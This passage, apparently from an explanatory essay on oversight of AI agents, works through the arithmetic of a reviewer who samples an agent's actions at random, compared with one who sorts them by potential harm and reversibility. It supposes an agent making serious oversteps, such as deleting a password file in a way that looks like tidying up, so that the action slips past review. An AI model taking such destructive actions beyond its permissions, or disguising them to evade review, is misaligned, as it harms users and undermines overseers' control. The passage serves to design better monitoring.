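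The reviewer could instead keep spending a minute on each action but read only 40 of the 100, chosen at random, and let the rest go ahead. On average, those 40 would include 1.2 serious oversteps, and the reviewer would stop 0.72. Once the list reached 120 actions, this would also be no better than reviewing everything.

It would be better to sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether the user could undo them. Easily reversed edits could go on a list for the end of the day, leaving the reviewer with the original 40. Some serious oversteps would end up on that list by mistake, because deleting a password file can look like tidying up. But even if the filter misplaced one of the three serious oversteps every day, the reviewer would stop an average of 1.2 of the other two, compared with 0.72 of the three when reading at random. The misplaced one would go ahead, and might be discovered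 that evening too late to reverse.
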